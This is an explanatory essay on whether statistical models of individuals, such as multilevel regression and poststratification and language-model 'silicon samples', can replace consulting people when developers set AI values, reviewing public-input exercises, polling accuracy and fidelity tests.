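# Can Learned Models of Individual People Stand In for Consulting Them?

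## What asking people provides and what a model might replace

Developers of AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave when people disagree about what is right. Value specification means deciding which values, priorities and rules an AI system should follow, and expressing them in a form developers can use to train or instruct it. Leading developers have begun to publish the results as a "model specification", a document describing how they intend their models to behave. Little independent guidance exists on how to write one, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

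Suppose a parent who is worried about a teenage child asks the family's AI assistant what the child has been asking it. The assistant could tell the parent, refuse, or tell only if the child seems to be in danger. A developer who wanted the public's view could recruit 1,000 people, ask them which it should do, and count the answers. Or the developer could build 1,000 statistical or language models, each using data on one of those people, and count the answers they predict. The developer could then use the same models for every new question without asking the people again.

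Consultation means asking the people concerned and using their answers. An imputed preference is one that a model predicts a person has, without anyone asking them. The 1,000 models in the example are individual-level models because each makes a prediction about one particular person, even if the developer later averages the predictions. A model that outputs only a national percentage is not individual-level, however accurate it is.

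*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes a "will matrix", a table with one row for every human being and one column for every item, such as a question, a value or a proposed rule. Each cell records how well that item fits that person's considered wishes. Consultation could fill only a small fraction of this table, because people have limited patience and the list of items is endless. The main argument for predictive models is that they could estimate the remaining cells.

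### Where a prediction can take the place of an answer

A developer could replace real people with simulated ones from the start, when writing the principles. For example, simulated people could vote on draft rules about parents and teenagers, and the developer could adopt the winning draft.

Models can also replace people's judgements in AI training. Developers commonly improve a model by showing it which of several responses people prefer, and this takes a great many judgements. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, built a scoring method that could supply some of them. OpenAI, which published the work on its Alignment Blog, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot responses to contested prompts, rate criteria for a good response and write criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data held around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The method scores a new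 response by the criteria it satisfies, so nobody has to read it. Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a diagnostic tool and do not propose it as a replacement for human raters, but training also needs scores that rank new responses automatically.

The remaining opportunity comes after release, when an assistant acting for a particular user has to decide something the user never mentioned. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, gives as a reason that models need to exercise judgement where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An assistant that infers from past chats what a particular parent or teenager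 would want is imputing a preference to one person, and it may act on that preference within seconds.

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture, but preferred to tell the agent about it themselves rather than have it infer their culture from location or language data. They were also more open to agents in medical and financial matters if the user kept final approval. The finding about inference covers only cultural tailoring, so it is weak evidence of a general objection to prediction.

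### Information and authorisation

Consulting people provides both information about what they think and authorisation, the act of giving another party the right to speak or decide for them. The two are easily confused, but a neighbour may know that the owner of a ladder would lend it and still not have permission to take it. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that a mother would want the assistant to keep her son's questions private. The developer would then have the information she would have given, but not her authorisation, and she may not know that anyone drew a conclusion about her.

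Asking people does not automatically produce authorisation either. A sample of 1,000 adults cannot sign away the rights of the millions who were not sampled, and ticking a box in a paid survey is a much weaker act than signing a mandate. Still, participants know they are being asked, can refuse, and can say something the organisers did not expect. People disagree about whether these features matter morally apart from the information they yield. Cases where predictions have replaced people, or might, such as election statistics, organ allocation and medical decisions, therefore need to be judged both on how good the information was and on whether anyone had authorised its use.

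### Three levels of accuracy

Information can be accurate about a population but wrong about every person in it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates three levels at which predictions may match human answers. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that the assistant should tell the parent when a teenager has asked about self-harm, about contraception, or about cheating on homework. The table below uses invented numbers, and its lower half shows predictions that give each person somebody else's answers.

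| | Self-harm | Contraception | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's answer | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben's answer | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Chloe's answer | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| **Mean answer** | **8** | **5** | **4** |
| Prediction for Ana | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Prediction for Ben | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Prediction for Chloe | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean prediction** | **8** | **5** | **4** |

Item-mean fidelity requires the average prediction for each item to equal the average human answer, the item mean. The shuffled predictions pass, as would a model that predicted the item means of 8, 5 and 4 for all three people. Distributional fidelity requires the predictions for an item to have the same spread and shape as the answers. The item-mean model fails because it predicts the same answers for everyone, while the shuffled predictions pass because each column holds exactly the numbers that the people gave. Individual fidelity requires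 the predictions to match how each person departs from the item mean. Ana is 2 points above the mean on self-harm, 3 below it on contraception and 1 below it on homework. The shuffled predictions fail because they put her at the mean on self-harm, 3 above it on contraception and 3 below it on homework. Shuffling the predictions between people preserved the averages and distributions but removed any information they held about Ana in particular.

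Common measures of accuracy can hide this. The lazy model misses the nine answers by 2 points on average. On a scale where accuracy is 100 minus the percentage error, it scores 80 without any information about Ana, Ben or Chloe. The shuffled predictions miss by 3.8 points on average and score 62, although they reproduce the distribution perfectly. A high score on such a measure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the item mean alone would have scored. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models' predictions in place of people's answers. By their criteria, 35 of the papers tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of those six reported how well predicting the item mean would have done, and Ahn and colleagues found low individual fidelity in their own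 tests.

How much fidelity a developer needs depends on the use. To set a single rule for all users, a developer might need only the distribution of answers. The mean of 5 on contraception would not be enough, because three indifferent people could produce the same mean as a group in which Ana and Ben flatly disagree. For an assistant in Ana's home, the developer needs Ana's own answer.

In the test of CoVal, the scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better than they predicted individual preferences. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people (685 earlier participants and 297 new ones) rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. When two responses had different scores, an individual participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking.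 Each response has one score for everybody, so when two participants disagree about a pair, the scores cannot match both of their preferences.

### Consultation in practice

Any substitute for consulting people has to be compared with what real consultation achieves, and that involves much selection and rewording. The best-documented early example is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) acknowledges that a small number of developers set the values of AI models at the time, and that the public had little opportunity to influence them. The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, with a list drawn from the public.

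For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to represent the United States by age, gender, income and geography. The survey company's tools did not let them balance the sample by race. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in a pilot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and submit their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements and required each person to cast 30 votes before submitting a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

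Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The researchers excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That proposal closely resembles the question about the worried parent, and the reason for excluding it is weaker now that AI agents act on users' behalf.

To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, which gave two groups, A and B. They then calculated a "group-aware consensus" score for each statement *s*:

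GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*)

The score multiplies the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees. If 90 per cent of both groups agree, the score is 0.81. If 99 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other agree, it is only 0.59, so a large majority cannot easily override a dissenting group. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. Matching that number put the cut-off at 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent agreement in each group. The researchers merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

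This process already used prediction in two places. The votes fill at most 14 per cent of the cells in a table of 1,002 people and 275 statements, so each group's agreement with a statement is estimated from the members who happened to vote on it. And in training, a language model, rather than the public, judged particular responses against the public's finished principles. Any simulated replacement would also have to reproduce who votes like whom across many statements, because the scoring method's two groups depend on it. Simulated votes that had the right totals for every statement, but were assigned to the wrong people differently for each statement, would scramble the groups and might produce a different constitution.

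About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two performed about equally in language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its answers were slightly less representative of American political opinion, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the spectrum, probably because it more often declined to take a side. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. The experiment also did not settle who writes such documents at Anthropic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists named individuals, several Claude models and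 many other contributors as authors.

OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025, and this one did change its Model Spec. The same 1,000 or so people whose criteria later went into CoVal took part. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four responses to each of between 5 and 20 prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same responses by its reading of the Spec (*Collective alignment*, 2025). The participants' and model's rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, with disagreements concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system separately turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals,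 deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

Nobody showed the participants the final proposals. They had said which responses they liked, and somebody else inferred general rules from those choices. The rules were therefore imputed preferences, even though they came from a consultation. OpenAI lists this among the limitations and concedes that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

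More recent exercises have been larger or more deliberative, but have affected models' principles less directly. The forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and discussed the issues in small groups before giving their views. The process is meant to elicit the opinions people hold after thinking, which a model built from their earlier answers may not predict. In December 2025 Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. This counts as consultation because people, not the AI, gave the answers.

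The most recent large survey by a leading AI laboratory is the Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The results that Anthropic (2026) published in June cover hopes, fears and regulation, and Anthropic announced no change to Claude's principles in response. Job loss worried 64 per cent of respondents, and 71 per cent wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. A model could in principle have predicted that figure, but the prediction would not have made respondents trust the companies more. Even a survey of this size has few respondents in less populous states. It reached 232 people in Alaska, and its margin of error in Wyoming was plus or minus 9.1 percentage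 points.

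## Estimating local opinion from national surveys

Most national surveys are far smaller than the Anthropic Public Record. Buttice and Highton (2013) calculate in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* that in a random sample of 1,500 Americans, only California and Texas would have more than 100 respondents, and 25 states would have fewer than 20 each. Averaging each state's answers therefore gives a very rough estimate of opinion in most states.

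Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) estimates local opinion from a single national survey. It models how answers vary with age, education, location and other characteristics, and predicts the answer of each type of person in each area. It then averages the predictions for each area, weighted by how many people of each type live there. The statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague introduced MRP in 1997. Political scientists and polling companies now use it widely, and election results provide a regular check on its estimates.

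### From survey answers to a state estimate

The online guide *Introduction to MRP* works through an example from 2018, when a large American survey asked whether employers should be allowed to leave abortion out of their staff's health insurance. The guide takes 5,000 of the survey's roughly 60,000 respondents and fits a regression to their answers. Without some extra terms for combinations such as education and age, the regression is:

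Pr(*y* = 1) = logit⁻¹(*S* + *A* + *E* + *D* + *βM*)

Here *y* is 1 if a respondent supports the proposal and 0 if not, so the left-hand side is the probability of support. *S*, *A*, *E* and *D* are numbers that the model estimates for the respondent's state, age group, ethnicity and level of education. *M* is +0.5 for a man and −0.5 for a woman, and *β* is the estimated difference between the sexes. The function logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any sum into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent and 1 becomes 73 per cent.

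The regression is "multilevel" because the state numbers have a model of their own:

*S* ~ Normal(*γ*₀ + *γ*₁*V* + *R*, *σ*)

*V* is the Republican share of the state's vote in 2016, *R* is a number for its region, *γ*₀ is a starting level and *γ*₁ is the effect of the Republican share. The formula treats each state's number as a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, centred on the value predicted from the state's vote and region. *A*, *E* and *D* come from similar curves centred on zero.

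With the guide's estimates, a white man in Alabama gets a sum of about 0.32, or a 58 per cent chance of supporting the proposal. A Black woman in California gets −1.19, or 23 per cent. (Both figures leave out age, education, the combinations and anything peculiar to the state.)

The second stage, poststratification, needs a table of how many people of each type live in each state. With 50 states, 6 age groups, 2 sexes, 4 ethnic groups and 5 levels of education, the guide's table has 12,000 cells, more than twice the number of respondents. Most of the predictions therefore concern types of people of whom the survey reached one or none. The estimate for state *s* is:

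*θ*(*s*) = Σ *N*ⱼ*θ*ⱼ ÷ Σ *N*ⱼ

Here *θ*ⱼ is the predicted support in cell *j*, *N*ⱼ is the number of people in that cell in the census, and both sums run over the cells in state *s*. Suppose a state had only two cells, one of 300,000 people with 58 per cent support and one of 100,000 with 23 per cent. The estimate would be (174,000 + 23,000) ÷ 400,000, or about 49 per cent. The unweighted result of a survey that reached equal numbers from both cells would be about 40.5 per cent.

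### How much the respondents count

Suppose a survey reached ten Hispanic people and all ten opposed the proposal. An ordinary regression with a separate term for each ethnic group would estimate Hispanic support at zero. A multilevel model instead uses what statisticians call partial pooling, which moves the estimate towards the average of the other groups, and moves it further when the survey reached fewer people in the group.

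A simplified version for a single state shows how strong the pull can be. Let *p* be the share of the state's respondents who say yes and *m* the share that the rest of the model predicts from the state's population, region and past votes. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*m*, where *w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *σ*²within ÷ *σ*²between)

*n* is the number of respondents in the state. *σ*within is the standard deviation of answers inside a state, about 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that divides people fairly evenly. *σ*between measures how much states typically differ from the model's prediction. If *σ*between is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, the ratio of the squares is 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 100, and *w* is *n* ÷ (*n* + 100).

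If the model predicts 45 per cent support in a state where 6 of 9 respondents say yes, the respondents get 9/109 of the weight and raise the estimate only to about 47 per cent. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of respondents if the share saying yes stays at two-thirds.

| Respondents in the state | Weight on their answers | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45% |
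| 9 | 8% | 47% |
| 100 | 50% | 56% |
| 900 | 90% | 64.5% |

Discounting the nine people's answers is reasonable, since a sample of nine has a standard error of about 17 points. But where a survey reached few people, the estimate then comes mostly from the model. On these assumptions, with a national sample of 1,500, residents' own answers would outweigh the prediction only in California and Texas, and in 25 states they would get less than 17 per cent of the weight. If a survey reached nobody in Wyoming, MRP would still produce an estimate for it, based on how similar people answered in states that resemble Wyoming in region and voting record.

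The model's estimates can be far off for places that really are unusual. If two-thirds of the people in the example state do support the proposal, the estimate from a sample of nine will average 47 per cent, about 20 points too low. The model assumes that so large a departure is nearly impossible, and nine responses are too few to outweigh that assumption.

### Tests against larger surveys

Researchers usually test MRP by applying it to a small part of a very large survey and checking whether it recovers the state averages in the whole. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, made the first systematic comparison of MRP with plain state averages, using more than 100 surveys on gay rights and data on the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well with very large samples. As the samples shrank, the plain averages became much worse, while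 MRP still worked well. Lax and Phillips concluded that about 1,400 respondents nationwide could be enough for respectable estimates.

That conclusion rested on two items, support for same-sex marriage and presidential voting. Buttice and Highton tested MRP on 89 items, each with at least 25,000 respondents. For every item, they drew 200 random samples of 1,500 people, ran MRP on each sample and compared the estimates with the state averages in the full data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates perfectly reproduced the pattern of differences between states. The average correlation for an item ranged from 0.09 to 0.91, with a median of 0.56, and was below 0.5 for 33 items.

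The correlation varied by subject, averaging 0.81 on 13 items about abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research and 0.51 on the rest. Buttice and Highton traced the difference to the state-level predictors, the Republican vote and the share of Evangelical Protestants and Mormons, which tracked state opinion closely on those 13 items and much less closely on the others. The results depended little on how strongly age, sex, ethnicity and education predicted people's answers. This fits how partial pooling works, because when a state has 15 respondents, almost everything that distinguishes its estimate from its neighbours' has to come from the state-level predictors.

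In *Mister P*, a reply on Gelman's blog, Lax, Phillips and the political scientist Yair Ghitza objected that Buttice and Highton's "true" state opinion was itself a noisy average, especially in small states, so even perfect estimates would not have matched it. Lax and Phillips guessed that the real correlations were about a third higher, which would raise the median from 0.56 to roughly 0.75. Ghitza reran the analysis with census counts, using MRP estimates from the full data as the truth, and got correlations about 40 per cent higher on average. This benchmark has its own bias, because it judges MRP partly by MRP. In *Being Careful with Multilevel Regression with Poststratification*, Buttice and Highton asked how much confidence a researcher with a single survey of 1,500 people would have without their article, since only two other published studies had examined samples that size, and together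 those covered only a handful of items.

The two camps also measured different things. Lax and Phillips expected a median error of about 2.7 percentage points per state with carefully chosen predictors. That is small for judging whether a majority in Ohio supports a law, but large for ranking states by their support if most of them lie within 3 points of one another. On nearly half of Buttice and Highton's items, the average error was more than three-quarters of the standard deviation of opinion across states.

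The Eurobarometer survey provides a firmer benchmark than the American tests had, because it takes a representative sample in every European Union country. The American tests had to treat the answers of a few dozen people from Vermont as the state's true opinion. Toshkov (2015), in *Exploring the Performance of Multilevel Modeling and Poststratification with Eurobarometer Data*, repeated the exercise with countries in place of states. He drew subsets of the whole sample, ran MRP with census data on ten items, and compared the results with each country's own average.

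### Samples that look nothing like the public

MRP can also correct a survey whose respondents don't represent the population. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used answers from 345,858 players of Microsoft's Xbox games console, polled during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. Men made up 93 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the electorate, and 65 per cent were under 30, compared with 19 per cent of the electorate. Their unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

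Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, and weighted the cells using 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. The average error across the 50 states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points.

Even 7 per cent of 345,858 is about 24,000 women, so the model had plenty of answers from under-represented groups. The data also included each player's party and previous vote, which together are strong predictors of the next vote. A developer who surveys chatbot users about what an assistant should tell a parent has no comparable record. If the users differ from other people of the same age, education and party in ways that affect their answers, that difference will bias MRP's estimate for the public.

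Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* found that the choice of characteristics mattered more than the sophistication of the method. It compared MRP with raking, an older technique that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample's totals for age, education and so on match the population's. The test used simulated samples of 2,000 and the four questions on which Pew's online samples had been furthest from the truth. With the same characteristics, the two methods removed bias from national estimates equally well.

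For some smaller groups, MRP did better. It removed 12 points more bias than raking did from the estimated share of Hispanic adults who voted in 2012. The online sample overrepresented registered voters by 17 points overall and by 36 points among Hispanic respondents. Raking had corrected only the overall figure, while MRP's table of cells corrected the proportion within each ethnic group. When Pew also applied raking to registration within each group, the results were nearly as good as MRP's. Among other groups, raking was more accurate for white adults and people with no more than a high-school education, while MRP was more accurate for college graduates.

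### The British election of 2024

The United Kingdom's general election of July 2024 was a harder test, because voters left the governing Conservatives for several parties at once. Britain elects one member of parliament in each of 650 constituencies, and any national poll covers few of them well. Labour won 411 seats (412 counting the Speaker of the House of Commons). The MRP forecasts listed in *Election prediction models* ranged from 430 to 516 Labour seats.

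YouGov (2024) forecast 431 Labour seats and named the right winner in 92 per cent of constituencies. The polling company Survation forecast 470, with a 95 per cent interval of 439 to 500 that did not include the actual result, and named the right winner in 83.8 per cent. In *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, Hanretty (2024) reweighted Survation's respondents to match the parties' actual national shares and reran the model, which then forecast about 406 Labour seats. The original respondents had been too favourable to Labour by 6 points nationally, and the model had spread that error to constituencies across the country.

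Correcting the national shares improved the estimates for individual constituencies much less. The typical (root-mean-square) error in a party's local share fell from 5.55 points to 5.08. That was still better than the traditional method of adding each party's national change to its previous result in every constituency, which had an error of 7.07 points even with the correct national shares.

The worst misses came in places where knowing how similar people voted elsewhere was a poor guide. Most of the constituencies with the largest errors had a strong independent candidate. In Blackburn, one of these, the typical error was 21 points. Survation's model was also less accurate where more people belonged to ethnic minorities, and YouGov said its model needed to handle Labour's decline in such seats better. The Week in Polls reported that 12 of 13 forecasting models had the Conservatives losing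 Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population, but they held it with a bigger majority.

Partial pooling tends to make areas look more alike than they are, and pollsters disagree about how to respond. YouGov uses an "unwinding" algorithm that estimates from past elections how widely each party's share usually varies across areas, then stretches the estimates to match. YouGov credits it with several correct calls. Hanretty doubts that it would have improved Survation's seat forecasts, and argues that it can hide problems in the sample because one error partly offsets the other. Unwinding can restore a realistic spread, but pollsters cannot tell from past results alone that a seat like Harrow East is about to go against the trend.

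### Why errors can cancel

Britain Predicts, which does not use MRP, made the closest forecast of Labour's seat total in 2024. It gave Labour 418 seats, only 6 too many, but named the wrong winner in 80 constituencies, according to *Election prediction models*. The total was close because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The forecast gave Labour 33 seats that the party lost, so it must also have missed about 27 that Labour won.

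*Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman, 2024) explains why this matters for MRP, using an example of two people whose true value on some measure is 0.

| | Predictions for the two people | Average squared error per person | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | −2 and 2 | 4 | 0 |

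Model 2's average squared error per person is eight times Model 1's, but its estimate for the group is exactly right. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which is 0.25 + 0.25 for Model 1 and 0 + 4 for Model 2. Only the first term affects a population estimate. Averaging cancels errors that vary from person to person, however large they are, but it doesn't remove even a small error that everyone shares, as happened with Survation's estimate of the Labour vote.

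MRP has the same structure. The error of its population estimate is Σ *N*ⱼ(*θ*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ) ÷ Σ *N*ⱼ, where *t*ⱼ is the true level of support in cell *j* and the other symbols are as before. Overestimates in some cells offset underestimates in others in this sum. Statisticians commonly score predictions by squaring each error and then averaging, but doing this across cells removes the offsetting, so the score does not measure the error of the population estimate.

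The model that best predicts individuals' answers may not give the best estimate of national opinion. Suppose religious belief strongly affects what people think an assistant should tell a parent, but believers and non-believers are equally likely to answer the survey. Leaving religion out makes predictions for individuals worse but hardly shifts the national estimate. Now suppose daily chatbot users hold different views from everyone else and are more likely to take the survey. Leaving out chatbot use biases the national estimate, even if it reduces accuracy for individuals no more than leaving out religion does. In simulations with variables of these two kinds, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO)...*, found that a standard score for individual predictions identified the best and worst models for population estimates but ranked those in between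 incorrectly. The best model also differed from one small area to another.

Kennedy and colleagues propose leaving out one cell at a time, predicting it from the others, and adding up the errors before squaring. In their simulations, this ranked the models correctly but made all of them look more accurate than they were. The best way to check an MRP model without a known result remains unsettled. *Survey Statistics* (2026), an April post on Gelman's blog, still treats the choice of cross-validation method as an open question.

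MRP is of little use for predicting a particular person's opinion. One cell in the *Introduction to MRP* table holds 23,948 white Alabamians of the same sex, aged 18 to 29, who did not finish high school. The model gives all of them the same probability. If that probability is 58 per cent and exactly right, a developer who assumes that they all support the proposal will be wrong about roughly 10,000 of them. In the terms of the earlier example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, MRP replaces one item mean for everybody with a separate mean for each type of person. Knowing where someone lives adds very little. Outside the cultural items, differences between states made up on average 0.9 per cent of the variation in Buttice and Highton's data.

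### Missing people and missing questions

MRP can estimate a state's or an ethnic group's average answer to an item in the will matrix described by Konya and colleagues, even when only a few thousand cells in that item's column contain answers. It cannot do this for an empty column, because each item needs its own regression fitted to human answers to that item. A survey of 40 questions therefore requires 40 models, as Pew Research Center notes. A language model prompted with people's profiles can at least produce an answer to a question that nobody has been asked.

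The groups also have to be categories in the census data. The survey behind the guide's example let people describe themselves as Middle Eastern, but the census data had no such category, so the guide counts them under "Other". It could not use religion either, although the survey had asked about it. Researchers can sometimes fill such gaps from other surveys, but this requires more modelling. Without that, a developer could not look up the views of Middle Eastern Americans, or of Hindus in one city, because there would be no cell for them.

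MRP can therefore replace a lot of extra interviewing. A developer who asked 1,500 or 5,000 Americans the question about the worried parent could use MRP to estimate support in each state. The estimate for a typical state might be within about 3 points if something already known about the states, such as religion or past votes, tracks opinion on the subject. The developer should expect less accuracy in places like Blackburn or Harrow East, where a community departs from the pattern, and would need a survey there to learn what people think. MRP still requires the first survey, and it does not justify applying that survey's answers to a new question. An assistant in Ana's home also could not use it to determine what Ana wants.

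## Language models prompted with people's profiles

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a researcher generates by prompting a language model with one person's profile after another. Morris (2025) reports in *Your Polls on ChatGPT* that by mid-2025 some startups were reaching high valuations by offering models prompted this way as replacements for human respondents.

### How a silicon sample is made

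The researcher usually takes the profile from a real person's answers to an earlier survey and writes it out in the first person. For Ana, from the example of the worried parent, it might read:

> I am a 41-year-old Hispanic woman and I live in Arizona. Politically I am slightly conservative, and I lean Republican. I go to church most weeks. I sometimes discuss politics with my family. Asked whether an AI assistant should tell a worried parent that a teenager has been asking it about contraception, my answer is

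A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next word. Suppose it gives "yes" 65 per cent here and "no" 35 per cent. The researcher can record those probabilities, draw one answer at random according to them, or take the likelier answer. If 100 people share this profile and 65 of them would really say yes, the first two methods give about the right figure, while the third predicts that all 100 would say yes. None of the methods identifies the 35 people who would say no. Ana, who rated telling the parent about contraception only 2 out of 10, is probably one of them.

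To estimate how common an answer is in a whole population, Argyle and colleagues (2023), who introduced silicon sampling, combine two quantities:

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*)

*V* is an answer and *B* is a profile, or "backstory". P(*V* | *B*) is the probability that the language model gives to the answer for that profile, P(*B*) is the share of the population with the profile, and the sum runs over all profiles. This is poststratification again, with a language model in place of the regression. The researcher takes the profiles from a representative survey, which corrects for the fact that the people who write most of the internet's text are not typical of the public. But the total is right only if the model's predictions for each profile are right. In MRP, those predictions are at least based on people's answers to the same question.

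### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues call a model's capacity to reproduce the response patterns of human subgroups its algorithmic fidelity, and propose four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). They should be able to infer important parts of the profile from the answers ("backward continuity"). The answers should follow naturally from the profile in form, tone and content ("forward continuity"). The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data ("pattern correspondence"). Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these criteria, but suggest looking for repeated support across different groups, measures and sources of data.

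"Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples" reports three studies of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In the first, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, and 2,873 people judged the lists. The judges thought that a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 per cent of the human lists and 52.2 per cent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent for guessing at random. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate partisans, but weaker evidence that it could reproduce their opinions, because a plausible answer can still be wrong.

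The second study used profiles from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, to predict presidential votes. The table shows the average predicted probability of a Republican vote and the share of respondents who reported voting Republican.

| Republican candidate | GPT-3 | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Romney, 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Trump, 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
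| Trump, 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have contained the 2020 result, and the model's error was largest that year. The correlation between predicted and reported votes, estimated by a method suited to two-way choices, was still high, between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three years. It was much weaker for independents who leaned towards neither party. However, the profiles included each respondent's party and ideology, and assuming that everyone votes for their own party's candidate would also correctly predict most partisans' votes.

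In the third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then compared how strongly pairs of answers went together in the human and generated data. The difference averaged 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not check whether the predictions matched each person's own answer, and did not expect them to. Their results therefore support using GPT-3 to study patterns in American politics, which was their aim, but do not show how well it predicts a particular person's answers. They recommended using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before a human survey, and noted that the first study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. But they also suggested that a model with established fidelity in a subject could be useful where no human data existed.

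### Too little disagreement

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo profiles of real people from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and asked it to rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied far less than the humans' did.

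The relationships between traits and ratings in the synthetic data were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and synthetic data, estimating how much each trait raised or lowered a rating with the others held constant. In 48 per cent of cases the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain, and in about a third of those cases they had opposite signs. A researcher might conclude from the synthetic data that older people felt warmer towards a group when they actually felt colder. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period, during which OpenAI could change the model.

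Unstable results give a developer too much freedom to choose an answer. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that changing only the order of the information in each profile, with the wording and content the same, could move national estimates by ten percentage points or more. A developer who wanted a particular answer about parents and teenagers could try several orders and publish the most convenient result. Even an honest developer would have no obvious reason to prefer one order.

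Differences in training may explain part of the contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned mainly to continue text, while ChatGPT had also gone through post-training, which turns such a model into a helpful assistant. Post-training can make a model less likely to give the rude, prejudiced or merely unusual answers that some real respondents would give. Lyman and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on the original GPT-3 study, compared versions of six open models with and without post-training. It changed both the simulated opinions and how readily the models completed the task, and they advised researchers to consider these effects when choosing a model for each project.

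A model that misses disagreement could change the outcome of a process like Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, which scored each statement by multiplying its levels of agreement in two groups. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supported would score 0.36, below the 0.723 cut-off for inclusion. If a language model predicted the majority's answer for everyone, the same statement would score 1 and enter the constitution.

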